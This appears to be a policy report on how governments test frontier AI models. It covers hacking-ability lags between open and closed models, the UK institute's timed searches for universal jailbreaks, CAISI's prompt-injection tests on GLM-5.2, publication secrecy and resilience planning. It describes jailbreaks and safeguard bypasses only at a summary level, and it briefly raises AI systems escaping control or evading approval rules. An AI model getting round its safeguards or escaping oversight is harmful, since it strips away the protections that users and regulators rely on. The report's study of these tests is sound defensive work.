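Independent groups can also be faster. The Chinese company Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, and four days later Artificial Analysis had scored it level with Kimi K3, according to SemiAnalysis, an AI industry research firm. Japan's AI safety institute published its assessment on 30 October. It found that the model's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. A government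 institute may well test more thoroughly, but a buyer choosing a model in August couldn't have waited for its results.

Non-government evaluators have limited independence from developers. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that Epoch AI produced, and had access to many of the problems. Governments have an advantage because they don't need developers' money, but the White House's recent involvement in the US centre's work weakens that advantage.

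Some independent groups also have special access to models, so access alone does not clearly separate governments from them. METR has tested some models before release by agreement with developers. The large biology trial of 2025 used models from three rival developers with the safety classifiers off. The British and American government testers stand out because they have lasting agreements with several rivals at once, and have used those agreements to run the same hacking tests on the strongest models with some of the safeguards off.

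Safeguards can distort a comparison between open and closed models. Suppose a closed model can do 60% of a set of hacking tasks, but its filters block half of those. A tester with ordinary access records a score of 30%. An open-weight model without filters scores 32%, so the tester concludes that the open model has caught up, even though it is far behind.

The American testers still had incomplete access. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that the centre tested the American models with their outer safeguards disabled, but didn't remove the refusals that the developers had trained into them. The centre may therefore have slightly underestimated what those models can do.

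No law stops a developer from giving METR the same access. The government therefore has a comparative advantage in making these comparisons, based on developers' trust and their wish to stay on good terms with the state. That advantage becomes exclusive only when the tests draw on secrets, as the NSA's do.

### The British comparison of safeguards

Comparisons can cover safeguards as well as capabilities. The UK institute measured how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, and it has found one in every system it has tested.

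Its best-known result concerns two leading models released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. Both would give forbidden answers about biology once an expert had found the right attack. Finding it took 10 minutes for the first model and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long.

The ratio is striking, but it comes from one pair of models. The expert had to invent a new attack for the second model but only had to find and apply an already public weakness for the first, so the result partly shows that one developer had left a known weakness unfixed. The institute didn't say whether the two models came from the same developer, so the result doesn't show that any one company improved.

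The institute's other results make a general trend look doubtful. Some very recent models fell to basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, while others withstood many hours of attack by specialists. Models that resisted requests about biological weapons were often much easier to break on other subjects. More capable models weren't reliably safer. In data from a public competition to attack AI agents, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted. The institute attributed most of the variation between developers to how much effort they put into their defences and which models they chose to protect.

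Readers would want names for a finding like this, but the institute doesn't identify any model or company. It explains that it wanted to illustrate broad trends and not "to benchmark or compare specific models or developers", which describes the decision more than it justifies it. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a factsheet released with the results, says the government was publishing them to strengthen transparency and build trust.

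There are good reasons to leave out the names, though these may not have been the institute's own reasons. A list of the weakest safeguards would help attackers choose a model, as published nuclear scores would. The institute also depends on companies giving it access voluntarily, and a company that came last might stop cooperating. According to UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies before December 2025, so even an anonymous comparison was more open than its usual practice.

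The institute does name developers when it writes about a single model, though it won't rank one named company's safeguards against a rival's. When it evaluated the hacking ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

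### How far open-weight models trail

UK AISI's July 2026 comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, does name the models. It puts open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The institute measured the lag by finding an earlier closed model that did about as well and counting the months between the two releases. The lag gives defenders some time to prepare before others can get the same ability without safeguards.

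The testers used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, and allowed five attempts at each. They also used a series of simulated networks. In the main one, called The Last Ones, a model has to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

The US centre made similar comparisons using its own hacking tests and a wider set covering subjects such as mathematics and science. Opus is a series of models from Anthropic.

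| Open-weight model | Tests | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | UK, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK, simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | US, hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | US, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | UK, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
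| DeepSeek V4 Pro | US, all subjects | GPT-5 | 8 months |

The two governments matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to the same American model even though their tests differed, which makes the four-month figure more credible. The seven-month figure rests on fewer exercises, and the institute treats it as weaker evidence. DeepSeek V4 Pro also did worse on the simulated network than the headline range suggests. It fell short of Sonnet 4.5, a closed model seven months older that wasn't among the best models at hacking even when it came out.

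A lag in months also doesn't show how large the difference in ability is. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen. GLM-5.2 came out two months later and matched a model from before those jumps. When the US centre ran ExploitBench, a public test of turning software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 41% and Mythos Preview 57%. The lag behind those two models couldn't be measured until an open-weight model matched them, and the institute warned that its figures didn't predict when one would.

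Price also affects how much the lag matters. At advertised prices, a full attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek's model. Repeated attempts help if the model succeeds occasionally, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

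### What 400 points mean

The US centre combines each model's test results into a single score using item response theory, a statistical method developed for exams. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the method gives the model's chance *p* of solving the task as:

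*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability θ equals the task's difficulty δ has a 50% chance of success. The odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, equal e^(θ − δ), so a fixed difference in ability between two models multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. The centre sets its scale so that a gap of 400 points multiplies the odds by 10, which means a gap of *D* points multiplies them by 10^(*D*/400).

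If one model solves a task 50% of the time, its odds of success are 1 to 1. For a model 200 points lower, those odds are divided by 10^(200/400), or about 3.16, giving 0.316. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so the lower model's chance of solving the task is 0.316 / 1.316, or about 24%.

| Chance that the stronger model solves a task | Chance for a model 200 points lower | Chance for a model 400 points lower |
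| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 74% | 47% |
| 50% | 24% | 9% |
| 10% | 3% | 1% |

The same gap in points looks small on easy tasks and large on hard ones, so a weaker model can seem nearly as good as a stronger one if a developer reports mostly easy tests.

In the centre's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 199-point gap to Opus 4.6 is almost the same as the gap in the worked example, so where Opus 4.6 solves half of the tasks, DeepSeek's model would solve about 24%. The 460-point gap to GPT-5.5 means that where GPT-5.5 solves half, DeepSeek's model would solve about 7%. Each score has a margin of error of nearly 30 points. If the errors are independent, the gap to Opus 4.6 is probably between 160 and 238 points, and the 24% could be from about 20% to 28%.

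A single score also hides a model's strengths. The method assumes that a better model is better at everything, yet DeepSeek's model scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests. It was well behind on a private programming test (44% against 60%) and a test of abstract reasoning (46% against 63%). The overall score would mislead someone who wanted a model for mathematics.

The score also depends on which tests go into it, so a tester could favour one side by choosing tests that suit it. The centre guarded against this by committing to its list of tests before it saw the results. It also gave each of five subjects equal weight, so the three mathematics tests together counted no more than the single hacking test.

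### The American assessments of Chinese models

The centre's first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, in 2025, found them behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The centre's tasks include supporting American industry, so a reader might suspect bias, but its later evaluations give some reassurance. The centre reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, and that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

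Its assessment of GLM-5.2 also shows how an outside test can correct a developer's claims. Z.ai had ranked the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding. The centre agreed that it was probably the best open-weight model for coding. But on the private programming test it scored 42%, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8, and was significantly below even the older Opus 4.6.

The centre also compared the safeguards of named models, which the UK institute had avoided in its trends report. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it refused none of the 10 tasks that involved building an attack step by step without a stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive questions about biology much more often than the American models did. However, when the centre tried 31 publicly known attacks that hide instructions in an email or document, none tricked the model into obeying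 them. The comparison is of limited use for judging the risk of misuse, because anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can remove its refusals.

The results of the joint British and American test of Kimi K3 came out on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's launch and shortly before the planned release of its weights. On the same simulated network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, GLM-5.2 completed 11, and the best American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps once in 10 attempts, while the two best models did so six and seven times.

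The most serious kind of attack in ExploitBench is running the attacker's own code on a target. Kimi K3 never managed this, while the leading models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. NIST warned that Kimi K3's place on the 400-point scale was less certain than other models' because it came from this benchmark alone. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on the benchmark in this assessment and 21% in the centre's report a week earlier, which is a reason not to give much weight to gaps of a few points.

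GLM-5.3 shows why quick assessments of open-weight models are valuable. Z.ai said it would hold back the model's weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During those two weeks, a government could still have warned defenders or asked the company to wait longer. The US centre also published on this model.

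### The order to stop publishing

All the evaluations except the two DeepSeek ones appeared after the White House had reportedly told the centre to stop publishing. On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had directed the centre to pause public reports of its model reviews while they put Executive Order 14409 into effect. One of these officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's report, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre was to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the executive order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

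NIST's list of the centre's publications shows what came out afterwards:

- the assessment of GLM-5.2, which the centre finished on 8 July and released on 17 July
- the joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July
- a publication on GLM-5.3, after its launch in August
- guidance for developers on preparing for incidents during training and testing
- the draft guide to uplift studies on 24 November.

ABC News was therefore too broad in November when it said that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". But the list contains no new report devoted to an American model. The AI Action Plan tells the centre to publish evaluations of Chinese models, which may be why those continued.

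The centre still published some American results, because it needed them for comparison. Its report on GLM-5.2 gives scores for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on nine tests, including two on hacking. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on one of the hacking tests and worse on the other. If the halt was meant to keep American models' hacking scores secret, it didn't fully succeed.

It is hard to tell how much the halt changed. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 but had published only a few. On NIST's list, the last joint British and American report on an unreleased American model is from 2024. The order may have stopped reports that would have appeared that summer, or it may have formalised the centre's existing practice of publishing few of its evaluations.

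### The case for secrecy and the case against

A classified benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect, a reason given by a critic, Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. Secrecy also keeps test questions out of models' training data and stops criminals from learning which model is best at hacking. Companies may share more if they know embarrassing results will stay private.

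These reasons support keeping things such as test questions, working jailbreaks and unfixed flaws secret, but they give much less support to hiding the rules. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, makes this argument for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that usually opposes regulation. The paper criticises the unpublished framework of August 2026, not the June halt. Londoño accepts that officials should withhold anything that could help with a cyberattack, but sees no justification for hiding the criteria or the definition of a covered model. If outsiders can't check the process, they may suspect favouritism whether a model passes or fails.

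Londoño goes further and calls a framework like this worse than none, arguing that the purpose of testing is to build public trust. That conclusion is too strong, because testing also lets developers fix weaknesses and lets the government know what to expect, even if the results stay secret. But the argument about favouritism is sound.

Hickok, who heads research at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, compares the system with drug approval and car safety regulation, where the government publishes its criteria and keeps records that courts and outside experts can examine later. Executive Order 14409 doesn't require even an unclassified summary for Congress. The comparison isn't perfect, since some details of AI tests could help hackers and crash test results carry no similar risk, but publishing a threshold wouldn't help anyone hack a network.

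Some of the pressure for openness comes from the president's own party. In June the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He supported the NSA's role but argued that public findings help other researchers build better tests and American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

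Secrecy can also favour large companies over small ones, because a company can't prepare for rules it hasn't seen. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the biggest developers have already seen the framework, while most makers of open-source models haven't, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants it published.

The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and received 132 pages in September, but they revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The administration later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement it had made that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

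### Does a secret comparison still discipline developers?

A developer can improve its model after a private test without anyone else seeing the result. After the UK institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them, but the institute couldn't confirm that the final version worked because of a problem with the model's setup for the test. The public knows this only because the institute reported it. If the test had been secret, OpenAI would have had less reason to prove that the fix worked.

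This kind of private correction doesn't need a comparison, but a comparison adds pressure because it shows that a rival has done better. If an engineer can tell the company's managers that their safeguards lasted 10 minutes and a competitor's lasted seven hours, the managers can't easily reply that stronger protection is impossible. Testers could apply that pressure privately by telling each developer where it stands among unnamed rivals. This would work best on companies that already care about the result or fear a leak.

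Customers such as hospitals, banks and power companies can't respond to a ranking they haven't seen, but government buyers could act on unpublished results. The US centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to support the evaluation of AI systems at the point of purchase. A developer that wanted the government's business would have to take the results seriously.

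A government can also use its legal powers, as the US government did when it forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June. Officials were concerned that users could get around the model's safeguards, a Wall Street Journal reporter explained in PBS News' *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, but few details were public. The withdrawal disciplined Anthropic, but other developers could learn little from it. The UK institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, so finding one in Fable 5 wouldn't show that the model was worse than its rivals unless they were compared. Without that comparison, rival developers couldn't tell whether they had to strengthen their safeguards or just avoid conflict with the White House.

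Testers could publish more without helping attackers by borrowing a practice from computer security. Researchers who find a flaw in a program often tell its maker privately, wait a fixed time for a repair, and then publish. A government testing safeguards could give each developer perhaps three months to fix any weaknesses, then repeat the test and publish both results with the company's name. Attackers would learn little from weaknesses that had been fixed, and a developer that had done nothing would have to explain why. But developers grant access voluntarily, so one that expected to come last could refuse to take part.

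## Planning for harm that gets through

Even if every closed model had perfect safeguards, an open-weight model with similar abilities would probably appear within months, and anyone could remove its protections. Societal resilience is a society's capacity to withstand, absorb and recover from harm that prevention has failed to stop. People working on resilience assume that some dangerous ability will reach those who want to misuse it, and aim to minimize what they can achieve with it.

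### Adapting to abilities that spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes harm from AI as a chain of five steps. A developer creates an ability, the ability spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes a first harm, and that harm has wider effects. Most work on advanced AI acts on the first two steps, by changing what models can do or who can use them. Adaptation takes the abilities and their spread as given, and acts on the last three steps to reduce the damage. People who work on climate change make the same distinction between cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer world.

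Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. For a terrorist group that uses AI to attack a power grid, the three might look like this:

| Type | Purpose | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoidance | Make the attack harder or riskier to attempt | Agreements between countries to track and prosecute attackers |
| Defence | Stop the attempt from succeeding | Repairing software flaws, sharing warnings between operators |
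| Remedy | Limit the damage if it succeeds | Backup power for hospitals, drills for restarting the grid |

They want more adaptation mainly because AI abilities get cheaper to develop. The computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, the number of possible developers grows until no government can supervise them all. Restrictions on models also hinder good uses. A filter that blocks questions about viruses may stop a terrorist, but it also gets in the way of students and people working on cures.

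Toner makes a similar argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, which distinguishes two targets for policy: the frontier and a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the power grid. The frontier gets more expensive to reach every year, but a fixed level gets cheaper every year once somebody has reached it. Terrorists need only the fixed level, and keeping it from them permanently would mean controlling smaller and smaller computers, eventually including laptops.

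Toner therefore suggests treating the delay as an adaptation buffer, the time between when an ability first appears in a leading model and when it becomes widely available. Governments can lengthen the buffer by slowing the spread for a while, or by forecasting the ability before it arrives. They can use the time to stockpile protective equipment, build factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine, or help operators of critical infrastructure improve their security.

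People who favour resilience disagree about how much it can do. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* recommends it as the overarching approach to catastrophic risks. Toner warns that adaptation may fail if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive together, and has less hope for it against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience of machines more capable than themselves. Bernardi and colleagues do apply their framework to loss of control, with measures such as requiring a person to approve high-stakes decisions. Such rules could stop institutions from gradually handing too much to AI, but they would probably do little against a system that could evade them.

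### How long the buffer lasts

Suppose a developer gives the US government a new model on 1 January, then releases it to trusted partners and the public at the same time, on 31 January. The UK institute found that recent open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability. If that gap holds, an open-weight model will match this one between the end of May and the end of August. Defenders would then have about five to eight months from 1 January.

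That is just enough time to repair a piece of software. The software industry usually publishes a new flaw 90 days after its discovery or, if a patch is ready sooner, about 45 days after the patch, according to Anthropic's update on its own search for flaws. The 45 days give users time to install the patch. If testers find a flaw on 1 January and the software's maker takes 85 days to write a patch, the process ends around 11 May. If they find it on 1 April, the process ends around 9 August, which is too late if the open-weight model is released in May.

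The buffer can also be shorter than the example suggests. Anyone who finds a jailbreak can misuse the closed model from the day of its release, and someone could steal it before then. If an ability first appears in an open-weight model, there is no buffer. The lag has also shrunk since 2025.

### What developers can and can't do

An AI developer can warn a hospital that its software is unsafe but can't make the hospital replace it, and has no authority over water companies or fire services either. Governments have such authority or can create it. In July 2026, the British Treasury designated four global cloud providers as critical to the financial sector, which lets regulators demand information from them and test their resilience.

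Developers also have little reason to pay for this work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that securing a town's water supply would cost $1 million and prevent $5 million of expected damage to the town. A developer might gain only $50,000, through a better reputation or a lower risk of lawsuits, so it wouldn't pay. Its rivals would benefit too, because the water supply would also be safer against attacks that use their models.

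Software is an exception, because a developer with a good enough model can find flaws in other people's programs cheaply. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source groups access to the Mythos model so they can look for flaws in critical software before attackers find them. Anthropic also reports some flaws directly to open-source projects.

The project has found flaws much faster than anyone has fixed them. By 22 May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities across 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 patches, according to figures quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public ledger held 37,966 findings in early November, with 217 marked as fixed. Anthropic had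 added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes.

VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it isn't a neutral judge of a project that gives such information away. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis on a German website about AI, pointed out that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair flaws in their own products without outsiders knowing. The count leaves out those repairs, so the number of fixes Glasswing has led to may be higher than 217. For open-source software, though, the slow pace since September is hard to dismiss.

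Many open-source programs depend on a few volunteers, who have to check each report before they can act on it. Some reports are wrong or repeat earlier ones. VulnCheck counted 1,654 duplicates in the ledger, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about it. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot project in which GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 checked reports for six projects, to spare maintainers this work. If checking and repair are the scarce resources, paying maintainers may do more for security than giving another organisation a model that finds flaws.

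### Section 2 of Executive Order 14409

Section 2 of the order deals with defending computer systems. Its most relevant part gave the treasury secretary 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, together with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can take part if they choose. The clearinghouse has four jobs:

- coordinating who scans which software, so that several groups don't all search the same program
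- finding flaws and checking that they are real
- deciding which flaws are most urgent
- coordinating the repairs and the distribution of patches.

These jobs fit the problems Glasswing ran into. A government has a comparative advantage in them, but others can do them too, since GitHub and Microsoft did some of the same work on a small scale. Rival developers may be more willing to share their findings with a public body than with each other. The NSA may also know which kinds of flaws foreign hackers are using, which would help set priorities.

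The NSA's involvement also creates a conflict of interest, because an unrepaired flaw can be useful for the agency's own hacking. A developer that reports a serious flaw to the clearinghouse may wonder whether the agency will want it repaired quickly. The order doesn't specify how officials should resolve that conflict.

Other parts of Section 2 show that the government has more authority over its own systems than over those run by others. CISA must issue binding directives to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems. For state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, it only has to "facilitate access" to security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Access may not help a small hospital if nobody there can use the tools.

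The order also provides no new money. It asks the White House budget office to check whether existing grant programmes have funds for applicants developing AI that detects vulnerabilities. Such grants would support finding flaws, but the backlog is in repairing them.

### The encryption warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers that could one day break much of the encryption in use now. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI helped explain the urgency when they jointly announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in cryptographic methods now used on the internet.

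These weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so a software patch can't remove them and organisations have to replace the affected methods. The two companies said that NIST's post-quantum standards don't share the weaknesses and that the public faces no immediate threat. They had promptly reported the discoveries to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They are keeping secret how and when they found the weaknesses, so outsiders can't tell how much time the government had before it issued its warning.

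The developers made the discovery, but governments could use it in ways the developers couldn't. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The NCSC could then confirm to the British public that the discovery was new and valid without naming the affected algorithms.

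Governments can also set deadlines. Earlier in 2026, an executive order moved the deadline for American federal agencies to adopt quantum-resistant encryption from 2035 to 2030 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Britain kept its own timetable, under which the highest-priority systems must move by the end of 2030, but the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said its dates "aren't optional". Developers can set deadlines only for themselves, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they brought their own moves forward to the first half of 2027. Both companies also joined Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in supporting the American guidance (Anthropic, 2026, *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*).

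The case is good evidence that general preparation is worthwhile. Whitehouse estimated that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic. Organisations had adopted it because they feared quantum computers, but it also protected them against a discovery made with AI.

That 70% is a share of traffic, however, and a few large online services carry much of the internet's traffic. The rest may include old equipment that is hard to replace. An executive at Keyfactor, a security company, told Otto that the change would be hardest for critical infrastructure and other organisations short of money and staff. Keyfactor has a commercial interest in the change, but the claim is plausible.

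The dates also show the limits of an adaptation buffer. Replacing encryption across a government takes years, so five to eight months would have been far too short if the work had started with the discovery. One replacement won't be enough, either. On 30 November, Anthropic published separate research that slightly weakened the mathematical case for two of the new standards, though it found no practical way to break them. Operators therefore need systems that let them change the encryption again without rebuilding everything else.

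### What exercises find

A crisis exercise tests emergency plans by having the people who would carry them out respond to an invented emergency. The UK institute ran several during 2025 with national security partners and other parts of government. Beaumont wrote that the exercises helped teams plan for emerging abilities and coordinate faster in a crisis, but gave no scenarios or results. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the exercises improved anything.

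More is public about an exercise that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) ran with the Ministry of Defence. About 120 leaders from finance, government and defence took part. In the scenario, attackers faked satellite navigation signals across a region, several undersea cables were damaged, and hackers struck a station where cables come ashore. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told a defence summit on 1 December that many of the plans firms had designed on their own had failed (YAC News, *FCA chief says Britain is unready for cyber and hybrid attacks*, 2026).

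The firms knew their own weaknesses but were less sure about the risks they shared with competitors. A bank may sensibly plan to switch to a backup provider if its main one fails, but if ten banks switch to the same backup at once, it may fail too. A regulator that sees all ten plans can spot this risk, which no bank could find from its own records alone. This is a strong argument for governments to lead such exercises, and it applies to hospitals and power companies as much as to banks.

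The exercise is weaker evidence that better planning would have worked. The scenario didn't test AI-assisted attacks in particular, and the FCA didn't compare firms that planned together with firms that planned alone. Rathi was also arguing for more preparation. He said the firms wanted more certainty about the threats before spending more on defence, which is a reason to give them better intelligence but also an easy excuse for delay.

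Officials who run an exercise for an AI-assisted attack might fail to act on its findings, or they might prepare in detail for the wrong attack. British pandemic planning had similar problems before Covid-19. In October 2016 officials ran Exercise Cygnus, which simulated a severe flu pandemic, and concluded that the country's plans and capability were not sufficient to cope with one. When Covid-19 arrived a little over three years later, the government still hadn't acted on many of the recommendations. In 2024 the public inquiry into the pandemic also criticised planners for concentrating too heavily on influenza.

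Regulators can require firms to act, but they don't always do so. In November 2026 the FCA, the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, warned in a set of non-binding practices that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack (Financial News, *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch*, 2026). Non-binding practices seem mild given that the NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC, *Cyber chief*).

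### Responsibility without enough staff

Governments are responsible for a whole society's defences, but they may not have enough people to run them. If a cyberattack cut off power to an American region for weeks, much of the federal relief effort would fall to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). More than 4,300 people left the agency in fiscal year 2025, about 17% of an average workforce of about 25,100, according to *FEMA Workforce*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO.

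The figure counts departures without subtracting new recruits, and some people leave every year. Departures were 55% higher than the year before, which implies about 2,800 in fiscal 2024 and an increase of around 1,500, or 6% of the workforce. Even so, FEMA officials told the auditors that the agency had lost experienced people and institutional knowledge through the departures.

How FEMA made its cuts is at least as worrying as their size. The agency had withdrawn its strategic plan in 2025, and it decided on reductions without working out how many people and which skills it needed. The administration also planned to cut the workforce by half. In September, Williams (2026) reported in *Judge rules Trump administration plan to cut FEMA workforce in half* that a federal judge had ruled that this plan broke the protections Congress had given the agency.

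FEMA's troubles weaken any plan that relies on government resilience to make up for poor safeguards. The agency has no forecast of its staffing needs for hurricanes, so it is unlikely to have a good one for an attack that nobody has yet seen. Developers still have no authority over emergency services, so FEMA's troubles don't strengthen the case for leaving the work to them.

### How much of this needs unreleased models?

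| Work | Does it need access to an unreleased model? |
| --- | --- |
| Backup power, stockpiles, drills for restarting a grid | No |
| Replacing old encryption | No, but a discovery made with such a model may show that it is urgent |
| Checking and repairing flaws that somebody has already reported | No |
| Deciding which threats to prepare for first | It helps, but tests of released models also show what will soon spread |
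| Finding new flaws before anyone outside the developer has the same ability | Yes |

Most of the work doesn't need access, and much of it would be worth doing even if AI stopped advancing. For example, hospitals need backup power during storms as well as cyberattacks.

In the worked example, early access supplies one month of a buffer of five to eight. The rest comes from the lag between closed and open-weight models, which defenders get even without early access. But the first month is more valuable than any later month, because only then are people with jailbreaks unable to reach the model. If open-weight models caught up further and the lag fell to two months, early access would supply a third of the buffer.

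In the encryption case, developers tested their own unreleased models and told the government what they had found, so officials could act without running the models themselves. This works only if the developer looks for the problem, recognises it and reports it promptly. A government that wants to check whether a developer has missed something still needs to test the model itself.

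## Does specialising make governments less dependent on developers?

A government depends on developers when it needs something that they can withhold and that is hard to replace. For example, even a government that holds weapons secrets has to ask a developer for the model it wants to test. Specialising could reduce this dependence by leaving the government with fewer things to ask for, or by giving developers a reason to agree to its requests.

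### What developers can withhold

Government testers may need seven things from a developer:

- access to its models, especially unreleased ones
- safeguards-off versions of those models
- user logs, the records of what people ask a model and what it answers
- technical explanation, such as how the safeguards fit together
- hosting and computing, meaning the machines that run the model
- staff, on loan or hired away
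- goodwill, such as repairing a weakness quickly when no agreement requires it.

Some tests have used most of the list. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that in 2025 OpenAI gave the UK institute prototypes of its safeguards, models without safeguards, internal policy guidance and access to its internal monitoring models. Anthropic also gave the US and UK governments access to its systems, and concluded that deeper access could help testers find more sophisticated weaknesses.

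| If a developer withholds | Nuclear and biological tests | Threat intelligence | Comparisons between developers | Resilience planning | Possible replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access to models | Testing waits for the public release | Agencies can't tell what attackers will soon be able to do | The ranking omits the newest model | Defenders lose their head start | The public version, or an open-weight model some months behind |
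| Safeguards-off versions | Refusals hide what the model knows | Little effect | The model looks weaker than it is | Planners underestimate a stolen or jailbroken model | Jailbreaks, which take time and may not reveal everything |
| User logs | Officials can't tell whether users are seeking weapons | Agencies can't see how attackers use the model | Little effect | Planners guess which kinds of misuse are common | Court orders, victims' reports, intercepted messages |
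| Technical explanation | Testers may mistake a faulty setup for ignorance | Analysts may misread the logs | A poor setup lowers one model's rank | Planners misjudge how reliable an ability is | Experienced staff, outside researchers |
| Hosting and computing | Secret tests need another secure home | Analysts search data more slowly | Testers run fewer models and fewer attempts | Defenders scan fewer programs for flaws | Government computers |
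| Staff | Few people understand both weapons and models | Few analysts can recognise AI misuse | Testers build weaker scaffolds | Operators get less help with repairs | Academics, newly trained officials |
| Goodwill | Weaknesses stay open | Warnings arrive late | A company that expects to come last drops out | Developers report discoveries late | Purchasing power, publicity, legal duties |

Governments can use money and time to make up for a lack of computing power or staff, but not for a lack of access to an unreleased model, because testing a different model wouldn't answer their questions about that one.

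### Two opposing arguments

The argument that specialising reduces dependence has four steps:

1. General safety research on frontier models takes a lot from developers, including computing, staff and a close view of how the models work.
2. Specialised work draws mainly on things a government already has, such as secrets, intelligence and authority.
3. A specialised government therefore has less to ask for.
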